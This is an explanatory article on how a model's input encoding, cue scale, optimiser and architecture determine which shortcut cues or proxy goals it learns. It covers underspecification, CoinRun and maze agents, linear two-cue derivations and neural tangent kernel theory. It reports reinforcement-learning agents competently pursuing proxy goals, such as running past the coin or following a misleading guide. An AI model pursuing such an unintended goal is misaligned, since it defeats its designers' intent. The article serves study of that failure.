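# How the encoding of a model's inputs affects which proxy goals it learns

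## What an input encoding is and what a proxy goal is

A machine-learning model works on numbers, and its input encoding is the rule that turns a situation into those numbers. A person sees a yellow line on a black background as one colour, but a neural network usually receives the image as three grids of values from 0 to 255, one grid (or channel) each for red, green and blue. This RGB encoding has no yellow channel, so the line appears as equally high values in the red and green channels and zeros in the blue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that people have no conscious access to separate colour signals. A network, however, can detect the line from the red or green channel alone.

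If every line is yellow, a network that finds the line by its red values behaves the same as one that finds it by its green values. If a line is red, only the first network finds it. Which of the two will training produce, and could the designer have determined this by encoding the colors differently?

### How a network settles on a cue

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The first layer computes weighted sums of the input numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. Training begins with random weights. Gradient descent then measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, changes each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats.

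The yellow line gives a toy example of this. Let $r$ and $g$ be the line's brightness in the red and green channels, and let the network output $w_r r + w_g g$, with a target of 1 for a yellow line and 0 for empty background. A yellow line has $r = g = 1$, so any weights with $w_r + w_g = 1$ give zero error, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) or even (3, −2). Because $r$ and $g$ are always equal in training, every step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. A red line shown after training scores $w_r$, which the training data doesn't determine.

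Redness and greenness are cues here. A cue is any property of the input that a model could use to choose its output. Having one equation with two unknowns, as here, is called underspecification, and the standard account is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that perform equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. The paper contrasts this with a structural failure, in which a model must use the wrong cue to perform best on the training data. Its example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' diagnostic judgement, so the best possible model on that data would use them, and retraining would reproduce the defect.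 When training is underspecified, retraining with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random start) can produce a different defect, or none. D'Amour and colleagues found such seed-dependent behaviour in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, using tests that deliberately departed from the training conditions.

A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell the two classes apart by shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when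 the objects' locations changed.

Researchers usually find out which cue a model has adopted by running a cue-conflict test, in which cues that agreed during training point to different answers. In the best-known version, they give a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant and record how the model labels it. They report shape bias as $n_s/(n_s + n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture.

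That ratio doesn't show how accurate a model is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. A cue may also win a conflict because the test image makes it conspicuous, so a conflict result is good evidence about what a model does when cues disagree and weaker evidence about what it normally relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. A standard image classifier kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, and 28% when they scrambled local shape. Earlier conflict tests had led many people to call such classifiers texture-biased.

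### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns from a numerical reward, without being given correct answers. It receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The intended goal is the one the designer wants the agent to learn. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward during training.

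CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), provides the standard example of a proxy goal. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents from pixels on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. Because the coin was always at the far right during training, the reward did not distinguish between getting the coin and going right. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

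An agent can pick up the coin without aiming for it, because coins often lie on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a script that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, which got it in 55.50%.

Instead of "go right", the agent might have learned to head for the wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. But the agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So two parts of one system, trained on the same pixels and the same reward, had learned different proxies.

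Goal misgeneralization is this competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations unlike those of training. It differs from a loss of capability, in which the system stops doing anything sensible. In slides for a talk on the work, Langosco and colleagues show a loss of capability in the same game by altering the contrast of the agent's observations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example of each failure in a 3D world, where an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and scored about zero. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and did worse, accumulating negative reward.

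Both of those breakdowns came from changing the encoding after training, a familiar problem that is easy to notice. Problems caused by the encoding used during training are harder to notice, because a model that has learned the wrong thing from it can appear to work well until the cues stop occurring together.

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test. For a path $\tau$ through the environment, they compute $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, its probability averaged over policies that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, its probability averaged over fixed reaction rules that pursue no reward. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led to the target's former location, and 0.07 to the paths of a policy that had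 memorised one route. The sums become intractable in larger worlds, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not formally define "low reward". Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task, which seems right.

### Encoding, data, architecture and reward

CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, not for going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the designer or user supplies a goal that is itself a poor stand-in for the real one. Changing the reward would not have fixed the agent's behavior, because the problem was that the coin never moved during training.

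When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. These are distinguishing levels, because the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour in them.

A network's architecture, or layout, affects which proxy it learns even when the data stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut with the stars and moons. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), each training image joined two tiles that both predicted the label, and changing only the activation function shifted which tile the network learned to use.

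Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of a model's leanings: architecture, training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method. They don't list input encoding separately. It could count as data or as architecture, and the choice is partly a matter of convention, since a fixed first layer that turns colour into grey has the same effect as supplying a grey image. But input encoding is worth studying separately because a designer can change it while keeping the situations, the rest of the network and the reward the same.

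### Encodings that lose nothing

Some encodings discard information. For example, no network can learn a rule based on colour from greyscale images in which the colours all become the same shade of grey. More surprisingly, training can produce different rules even when two encodings carry exactly the same information.

Encryption is an extreme example of an encoding that makes information harder to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) observes that a message and its encrypted form hold identical information by Shannon's measure, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. They are not equivalent to any real reader or learning algorithm, whose computation is limited. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models the learner can use. The information that the input $X$ gives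 about $Y$ is how much seeing $X$ improves the best prediction of $Y$ that any model in $\mathcal{V}$ can make. Under this measure, rewriting the input can create usable information.

Charton (2023) ran a cleaner experiment in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, training small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to find the largest number that divides two given integers. The experiment changed only the base in which the integers were written, keeping the task and the range of integers the same.

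| Base | Accuracy, integers drawn uniformly | Accuracy, small integers made common |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.7% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 61.8% | 97.4% |
| 30 | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| 31 | 61.3% | 97.2% |

In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the models learned that sort of test. Given two numbers whose greatest common divisor was 15, a base-10 model answered 5 and a base-2 model answered 1. Because 31 is prime, the last digit in base 31 shows only whether a number is divisible by 31, and the base-31 model answered 1 nearly every time. It was right about 61% of the time because roughly that share of random integer pairs have no common factor. Making the network larger did not help. However, most of the gap between bases closed once the training set contained many more small integers (right-hand column), so the encoding's influence has a limit.

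The bases made some rules easier to learn, and the resulting models differed in ordinary accuracy. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, by Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), the difference appears only on new inputs, which is closer to the yellow line case. They trained networks to accept two-letter words with identical letters (AA, BB) and reject the rest, left Y and Z out of training, and then tested the networks on YY and YZ. They compared two encodings, both of which gave every letter a unique code. With one-hot encoding, where each letter is a list of 26 numbers with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, the networks could not tell the two words apart. With an encoding that gave each letter three 1s in arbitrary positions, so that the letters' codes overlapped, the networks scored YY higher than YZ, though imperfectly.

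They also proved why this happens. Swapping Y and Z in the second position leaves the training set unchanged, because neither letter occurs there. If the swap also makes no difference to the learning procedure, the procedure will not systematically produce different ratings for YY and YZ. For ordinary gradient descent from a symmetric random start, this condition holds whenever the swap amounts to a rotation or reflection of the code, as it does for one-hot letters but not for the overlapping code.

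### When "goal" is a fair word

Shah and colleagues count a goal as any task that the model's behaviour can be viewed as performing well, so a model can have a goal without representing or desiring it internally. This definition is workable but permissive. Geirhos and colleagues are more cautious and adapt a rule from animal psychology, that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation.

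An image classifier gives one output and stops, so "cue" describes what it has learned as well as "goal" would, and assumes less. "Goal" starts to be useful when a system takes many steps and a single target predicts its behaviour in circumstances it never met in training, as "go right" predicted the run through the permeable wall. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more systematic evidence of this kind in maze agents. They gave trained agents pairs of objects in combinations absent from training and fitted one score per object to the agents' choices. The scores predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting, although training had not required the agents to be that consistent.

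Whether "cue" or "goal" suits a language model depends on what the model does. "Cue" is enough for a model that classifies sentences, while one that works through a long task with tools may deserve "goal". Shah and colleagues describe a case in between. They prompted a large language model with ten worked dialogues about evaluating sums, each containing two unknown values that the model had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Since all ten dialogues opened with a question, the model's copying that pattern would explain the result about as well, so "cue" is the safer word.

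## Why the scale and repetition of a cue affect what is learned

In the yellow-line example, the red and green channels always carried equal values, so the split of weight between them depended only on the random initialization. If one channel carries larger values, the training data still doesn't determine which cue to use, but gradient descent updates the two weights by different amounts. For a linear model, a few lines of algebra give the exact split.

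### Two cues in a linear model

Suppose every training example contains two cues, $c_1$ and $c_2$, each +1 or −1, and both always equal the correct answer $y$. The encoding multiplies the first cue by $a$ and the second by $b$, so the model receives $ac_1$ and $bc_2$ and outputs the score $s = w_1 a c_1 + w_2 b c_2$.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input which that weight multiplies. During training those inputs are $ay$ and $by$, so every step moves the two weights in the ratio $a:b$. Weights that start at zero stay in that ratio, and training on squared error stops once the score equals $y$. At that point $w_1 = a/(a^2+b^2)$ and $w_2 = b/(a^2+b^2)$, so for any input

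$$s = \frac{a^2 c_1 + b^2 c_2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

A larger scale increases a cue's contribution to the score in two ways. The cue's weight grows faster, and that weight then multiplies a larger input. With scales of 2 and 1, the learned weights are 0.4 and 0.2, so the cues contribute 80% and 20% of the score. In a cue-conflict test with $c_1 = +1$ and $c_2 = -1$, the score is 0.6, so the model's answer follows the first cue.

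This derived formula agrees with a general result. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) shows that when many weight settings fit a least-squares problem perfectly, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A cue encoded with large numbers needs only a small weight, so relying on it adds little to that sum.

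Repeating a cue has the same effect as enlarging it. If one cue appears in six channels and the other in one, all at scale 1, then all seven weights grow equally and the repeated cue contributes 6/7 of the score. Each cue's share depends on the sum of the squared scales over all the channels that carry it. Dividing each of the six copies by √6 makes that sum 1, so the two cues contribute equally.

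Relaxing two of the assumptions barely changes the result. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model grows more confident in the right answer, so their weights keep growing, but still in the ratio $a:b$. Starting from small random weights instead of zero adds only a small offset that training never removes, like the fixed difference between the red and green weights in the yellow-line example.

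### Optimisers that even out the steps

Large networks are usually trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with large and small gradients move at about the same speed.

Wilson and colleagues prove that for some least-squares problems, Adam and two related methods, started from zero, converge to weights that differ only in sign. The two-cue problem meets their condition, so both weights end at $1/(a+b)$ and the cues contribute in the ratio $a:b$ instead of $a^2:b^2$. The table gives the results for several encodings, with the second cue always in one channel at scale 1.

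| Encoding of the first cue | Its share under gradient descent | Its share under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| One channel at scale 2 | 80% | 67% |
| Six channels at scale 1 | 86% | 86% |
| Six channels at scale 1/√6 | 50% | 71% |
| Six channels at scale 1/6 | 14% | 50% |

Adam reduces the effect of a cue's scale but not the effect of its repetition. A designer who wants to cancel the effect of copying a channel has to know which optimiser is used, because the correction that makes the cues equally influential again under one optimiser leaves one cue clearly dominant under the other.

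Evening out the steps can help or hurt, depending on what the small signals are. Wilson and colleagues built a problem in which one informative input equals the label, two inputs are always 1, and each training example has a few private inputs that are 1 for that example alone. Under gradient descent, the informative input gains weight from every example and a private input from only one, and the model makes no errors on new data unless one class is far rarer than the other. Adaptive methods (Adam and its relatives) give all these inputs equal weight. On new data, the private inputs seen in training are 0, so the two constant inputs outweigh the informative one and the model labels everything positive.

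Wilson and colleagues also found that adaptive methods generalised worse on the real networks they tried, and warned practitioners against them. Their warning has not held up as a general rule. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples) on six benchmarks that contain a misleading easy cue, and Adam did better on all six. They also analysed a small network on data where the best boundary between the classes bends and needs two input dimensions. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary from one dimension, while Adam used both. They proved this for a version of Adam without momentum, which uses only the sign of each gradient. They don't claim that Adam is always better, and the 2017 construction by Wilson and colleagues is a good reason to avoid that claim.

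### Rotating and rescaling the channels

The RGB encoding has no yellow channel, and adding one by rotating the colour space doesn't change what the network learns about yellow lines. Suppose we replace red and green with a yellow channel, $(r+g)/\sqrt{2}$, and a second channel, $(g-r)/\sqrt{2}$, which rotates the colour space by 45 degrees. A yellow line then has the values $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, and gradient descent from zero puts all the weight on the yellow channel. A red line scores ½, the same as in the original encoding, where gradient descent from zero gave red and green a weight of ½ each.

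Halving the green channel makes the scale of red twice that of green, so a red line scores 0.8 and a green line scores 0.2.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input together leaves its predictions unchanged. For an algorithm with random parts, the probability of each prediction must stay unchanged. Ng counts neural networks trained by ordinary gradient descent as rotationally invariant, provided that their random starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction.

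Ng gives no proof for networks, but the result follows from the form of the first layer, which computes $Wx$, where $W$ is its weight matrix. Rotating the input to $Mx$ and replacing the weights with $WM^{\top}$ leaves the layer's output unchanged, because $M^{\top}M$ is the identity. The gradients rotate in the same way, so the two training runs match at every step. If the initial weights are drawn from a rotationally symmetric distribution, $WM^{\top}$ is as probable as $W$. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) shows that, with such a distribution, the first layer's initial values depend on the training inputs only through their dot products. Rotation preserves these dot products, but rescaling a channel changes them. In the two-cue problem, the dot product of two inputs is $a^2c_1c_1' + b^2c_2c_2'$, which is why the scales appear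 squared.

Moving the intended cue into its own channel doesn't help a rotationally invariant learner if the move is only a rotation, but making the cue larger does. Ng also proved that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even if only one input matters. In his experiment with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, one of them relevant, a rotationally invariant form of logistic regression approached 50% error. A form that penalises the absolute size of the weights, and so isn't invariant, stayed at a very low error.

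The invariance doesn't hold for Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight. In the two-cue problem with scales 2 and 1, rotating the inputs until one channel lines up with the training examples moves Adam's split from 67/33 to 80/20. For a convolutional network, the argument applies to mixing the colour channels in the same way at every pixel, but not to mixing distant pixels, because each filter covers only a small patch. The invariance also doesn't cover normalising images, which usually rescales the channels and can therefore change which cue dominates.

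Equal scales are not always the safe choice, because differences in scale often reflect real structure in the data. Whitening is the extreme case, since it gives the inputs equal spread in every direction. Wadia et al. (2021) found that whitening makes information in the data unusable during training and can reduce or prevent generalisation.

### Predictivity and availability

Outside toy problems, two cues are rarely exactly tied. Usually one is more reliable and the other is easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a given model can extract and use it.

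In their synthetic task, each example had two hidden values, a core cue that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that matched it at most 90% of the time. They multiplied each value by a chosen amplification, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two resulting vectors to form the input. After training a network on 3,200 examples, they tested it across a grid of cue values, including ones where the cues conflicted, and compared its reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier. They call the difference shortcut bias, and it ranges from −1 to +1.

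When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on that cue even when it was less predictive, for example when it was a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times larger. Deeper networks showed more of this availability bias. Networks with a nonlinear activation function showed much more of it than linear networks, which the paper proves have none.

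That result is compatible with the $a^2:b^2$ rule. The proof concerns whether a small change in a cue's scale alters the mix of independent patterns that make up the learned function. A linear network has only one such pattern on this data, so the mix can't change, but that pattern already weights the two cues by the squares of their scales. The experiments also differ from the two-cue problem because their cues were noisy and sometimes disagreed. One linear rule then fits the data best, and a linear model eventually reaches it whatever the scales are. Scale therefore determines which rule a linear model learns only when several rules fit the data equally well or training stops early.

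For networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), Hermann and colleagues derive that the model is more sensitive to the first cue when $a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$. Here $a$ is the cue's scale, and $\mu$ is the distance between the cue's average values in the two classes, which rises with predictivity. With their values, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time should overtake a core cue that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times the core cue's. This threshold is a theoretical result that predicts which cue the model is more sensitive to, but not by how much. The derivation assumes two very wide layers and tightly clustered data.

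The next experiment used images in which a circle's colour carried the shortcut and a square's colour carried the core cue. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied on the circle when it was four times larger than the square, even if the circle's colour was less predictive. A larger cue covers more pixels, so it is repeated in the same sense as the cue in the six-channel example.

Their most realistic test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown on the wrong background fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird made the networks rely more on it, as did deleting patches of the background, adding noise to the background, removing its fine detail or turning it grey. Most of these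 changes alter the picture itself. Greying the background is the closest to a change of encoding, and it worked without changing the bird, the labels or the network.

### Which cue wins, before any training

Scale and pixel count are easy to measure, but they don't cover cues like shape. A more general predictor is how easily a cue can be read from an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) passed images through networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier to identify each object's colour, shape or texture from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to identify, then shape, then texture.

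After training on images in which two of these cues agreed perfectly, networks represented colour far more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as before training. Sometimes the weaker cue was harder to decode from the trained network than from the untrained one, even though that cue predicted every label.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks would rely on an easy cue over a more reliable but harder one, using inputs of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue but not the hard one, which required an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two conditions is true). Networks relied more on the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time and the hard cue was right 90% of the time.

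In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues directly tested which cues networks follow, using simple shapes on a black background. Colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly in training, and the researchers then tested the networks on every combination of these cues. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all classified by colour close to 100% of the time. The fully connected network and the transformer agreed with the other cues only at the chance rate of one in three. When the researchers removed colour from the competing cues, size became the dominant cue.

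They explained the order by the complexity of each cue, estimated as the number of weights in the smallest network of one family that could learn it:

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

How easily a network learns a cue depends on how the cue is encoded, though Scimeca and colleagues present it as a property of the cue itself. Their objects were white, red, green or blue. In RGB, each of these colours switches on a different set of channels, so a network can tell them apart by summing the pixel values in each channel. A greyscale encoding could erase most of those differences. The study varied the architecture and the random initialisation but kept the encoding fixed, so agreement across three architectures doesn't show that colour is easy to learn under other encodings.

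The experiment is also a reason not to expect much help from Adam. Two of the three architectures were trained with Adam and the third, a transformer, with SGD, and colour was the dominant cue in all three.

### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned one cue, it may never learn another that is just as informative. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, and used the term for cases where frequent cues slow the learning of rare ones. With cross-entropy loss, an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently produces almost no gradient. If an easy cue is enough to classify most examples this way, those examples then contribute little to learning other cues.

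Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made the idea precise. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two cues in the data, and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to the second. The first cue starves the second if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if strengthening one cue lowers the final response to the other. They proved that this happens for two coupled cues of unequal strength, in a network simple enough to treat as linear. The two-cue formula shows the same behaviour: with $b = 1$, raising $a$ from 1 to 2 to 3 cuts the second cue's share from 50% to 20% to 10%, although nothing about the second cue has changed.

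"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, other architectures, the Adam optimiser and the usual regularisers (penalties or added noise meant to improve generalisation) did not restore the curved boundary. Spectral decoupling, the method the paper proposes, restored it by penalising large outputs instead of large weights.

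The remedy works in that example, but later theory has weakened the explanation that cross-entropy causes shortcuts. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved for linear networks that as the output penalty grows, the balance between cues approaches the one squared error gives. Squared error also favours shortcuts, and Hermann and colleagues had found their availability bias in networks trained with it. In the exact tie, neither the loss nor the penalty changes the balance, because every gradient points along $(a, b)$.

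### The neural tangent kernel

The theory that connects these results asks how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another. For inputs $x$ and $x'$, the answer is the dot product of two gradients,

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x'),$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $w$ its weights. This function is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If $K(x,x')$ is large, learning about $x'$ also teaches the network about $x$. For a linear model it is the ordinary dot product of the inputs. In a real network it changes during training, but as the layers become infinitely wide it stays fixed, and the mathematics becomes tractable.

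With a fixed kernel, a model's error can be split into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. When the model is trained on squared error, the error along each eigenfunction shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time, so patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first.

A model can learn some combinations of cues much faster than others. If two cues have equal scale, and the intended cue is always right while the proxy cue is wrong in 2% of examples, the best linear rule ignores the proxy. The pattern "both cues together" has eigenvalue 1.96, and "one cue minus the other" has eigenvalue 0.04. The model therefore reaches equal weights quickly, then moves towards the correct rule 49 times more slowly. Increasing the proxy cue's scale would give the proxy more of the early weight.

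Lim and colleagues applied the kernel to data in clusters, most of which share a shortcut. For a linear network, a pattern's eigenvalue rises with the share of the data in its cluster and with the squared length of the cluster's average input. The network therefore learns the shortcut patterns first. These patterns also keep more influence after training, but only if the data vary within each cluster. With very little variation, the network fits every cluster and their sizes stop mattering.

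According to the paper, a longer average input speeds up learning but can lower the final weight on that direction. For a typical member of the cluster, however, the product of the weight and the input always rises with the length of the average input. This product, derived here from the paper's formula, is $\pi m^2/(V + \pi m^2)$, where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m$ is the length of its average input and $V$ is the average variance.

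Lim and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary networks by measuring availability as how well a set of labels lines up with the top patterns of a network's actual kernel. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the labels a shortcut would give scored higher than the true labels on both Waterbirds and a dataset of faces. On handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, availability rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, which supports the 2023 finding about pixel area with a different measure and a different network. However, the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. They also identified the shortcut labels by hand, after looking at the networks' predictions.

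### Where the linear picture stops

When the two cues always agree in training, the weighting by squared scale also holds in deeper networks. In any fully connected network trained by gradient descent on the two-cue problem, each first-layer weight vector can move only along $(a, b)$, because every training input lies on that line. If the starting weights are small, the rest of the network receives the cues only through the combination $a^2c_1 + b^2c_2$. Later layers can transform this combination in any way, and may turn an 80/20 split into an all-or-nothing answer, but they can't change the relative weight of the two cues within it.

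The derivation doesn't hold when a cue isn't a fixed direction in the input. Unlike a channel's brightness, "triangle" has no scale that can be measured and changed, because triangles at different positions and angles switch on different pixels, and no single multiplier makes all of them stronger. For such cues, the best guides to what is learned are the kernel and how decodable the cue is from the untrained network, both of which depend on the architecture as well as the encoding.

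The fixed kernel also stops describing a network accurately once the network builds new internal features during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked networks trained on coloured digits and found that they learned the colour quickly, while the digit itself became dominant only later. Smaller training batches, which make each step noisier, reduced reliance on colour. Adding noise to the images increased it, even though the noise contained no information about the label. This fits Lim and colleagues' result that shortcuts have a lasting influence because of variation within clusters.

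Li and colleagues also offer a theory in which training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts and training on small batches favours the core cue. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each cue. Hermann and Lampinen used the full dataset at every step in their exclusive-or experiment, so the preference for the easy cue they found may be stronger than usual. But small batches don't remove the preference, since Hermann and colleagues found the same kind with batches of 64.

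All of these experiments trained classifiers on fixed datasets. A reinforcement-learning agent affects its own training data, because once it begins to follow one cue, it visits different places and sees different examples. Neither the two-cue formula nor the fixed kernel includes that feedback, so for agents they suggest which cue will be learned first but not which goal will last.

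## Colour channels and the goals of maze agents

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues first raised the question of colour channels in agents, though it was not about encoding. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. Unlike the coin in CoinRun, the line had no usual position, so the agent had to choose by appearance. It went to the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding trials where the only route to the gem ran through the red line. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than by shape.

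Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated why and first found that the agent often couldn't have detected the red line. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64×64, where each square of the largest mazes is two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

This makes the 89% figure weaker evidence of a preference, but doesn't fully account for it. Suppose an agent has no preference between the objects, goes to whichever one is visible, and is otherwise equally likely to reach either first. If the objects vanish independently, this agent reaches the gem first in about 65% of levels. The real agent's figure is well above that, so it clearly had a preference. But an agent that often can't detect its target may also learn a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall,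 alongside any preference for yellow. The original images had smaller flaws too. The red line contained a few yellow pixels, and the gem and the line were slightly different yellows.

### One hundred agents per condition

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without these problems. It always has 5×5 squares and no dead ends, so an agent can reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours, with every channel at either 0 or 255. A training run took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents for each condition. Agents within a condition differed only in their random seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the study can't separate their effects.

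Every agent ran through the same 1,000 new mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. Trained agents needed about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. On the way to a yellow line, agents accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first in 80% of mazes counts as a full preference.

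With the game's usual textured backgrounds, the result depended on the colour of the test line:

- Against a red line, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem, and several had no preference.
- Against a green line, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.
- Against a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate.

A researcher who ran only the red-line test would conclude that these agents follow colour, whereas the green-line test alone would suggest that many of them follow shape.

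### Why a green line can look like a shape preference

The toy model of the yellow line from the first section produces both results once it has an extra term for shape. Let an object's score be

$$w_r r + w_g g + s\,\ell,$$

where $r$ and $g$ are its red and green values, $w_r + w_g = 1$, and $\ell$ is 1 for a line and 0 for a gem. The number $s$ is a small bonus for having the right shape. This is an illustration, not something fitted to the agents. With $s = 0.2$, the scores are:

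| Object | Agent using only red | Agent using only green | Agent using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red line | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Green line | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Blue line | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three agents give shape the same small bonus, but the green-channel agent appears to follow shape when the test line is green and colour when it is red. In the green channel, a green line is identical to the yellow line from training, and a red line is invisible. The red-channel agent shows the opposite pattern.

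Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mostly through the agent's arbitrary choice of channel. That seems right, but shape still matters. With $s = 0$, the green-channel agent would be indifferent between a green line and a yellow gem, because both are fully bright in the green channel. To prefer the line, it needs either some sensitivity to shape or a negative weight on red.

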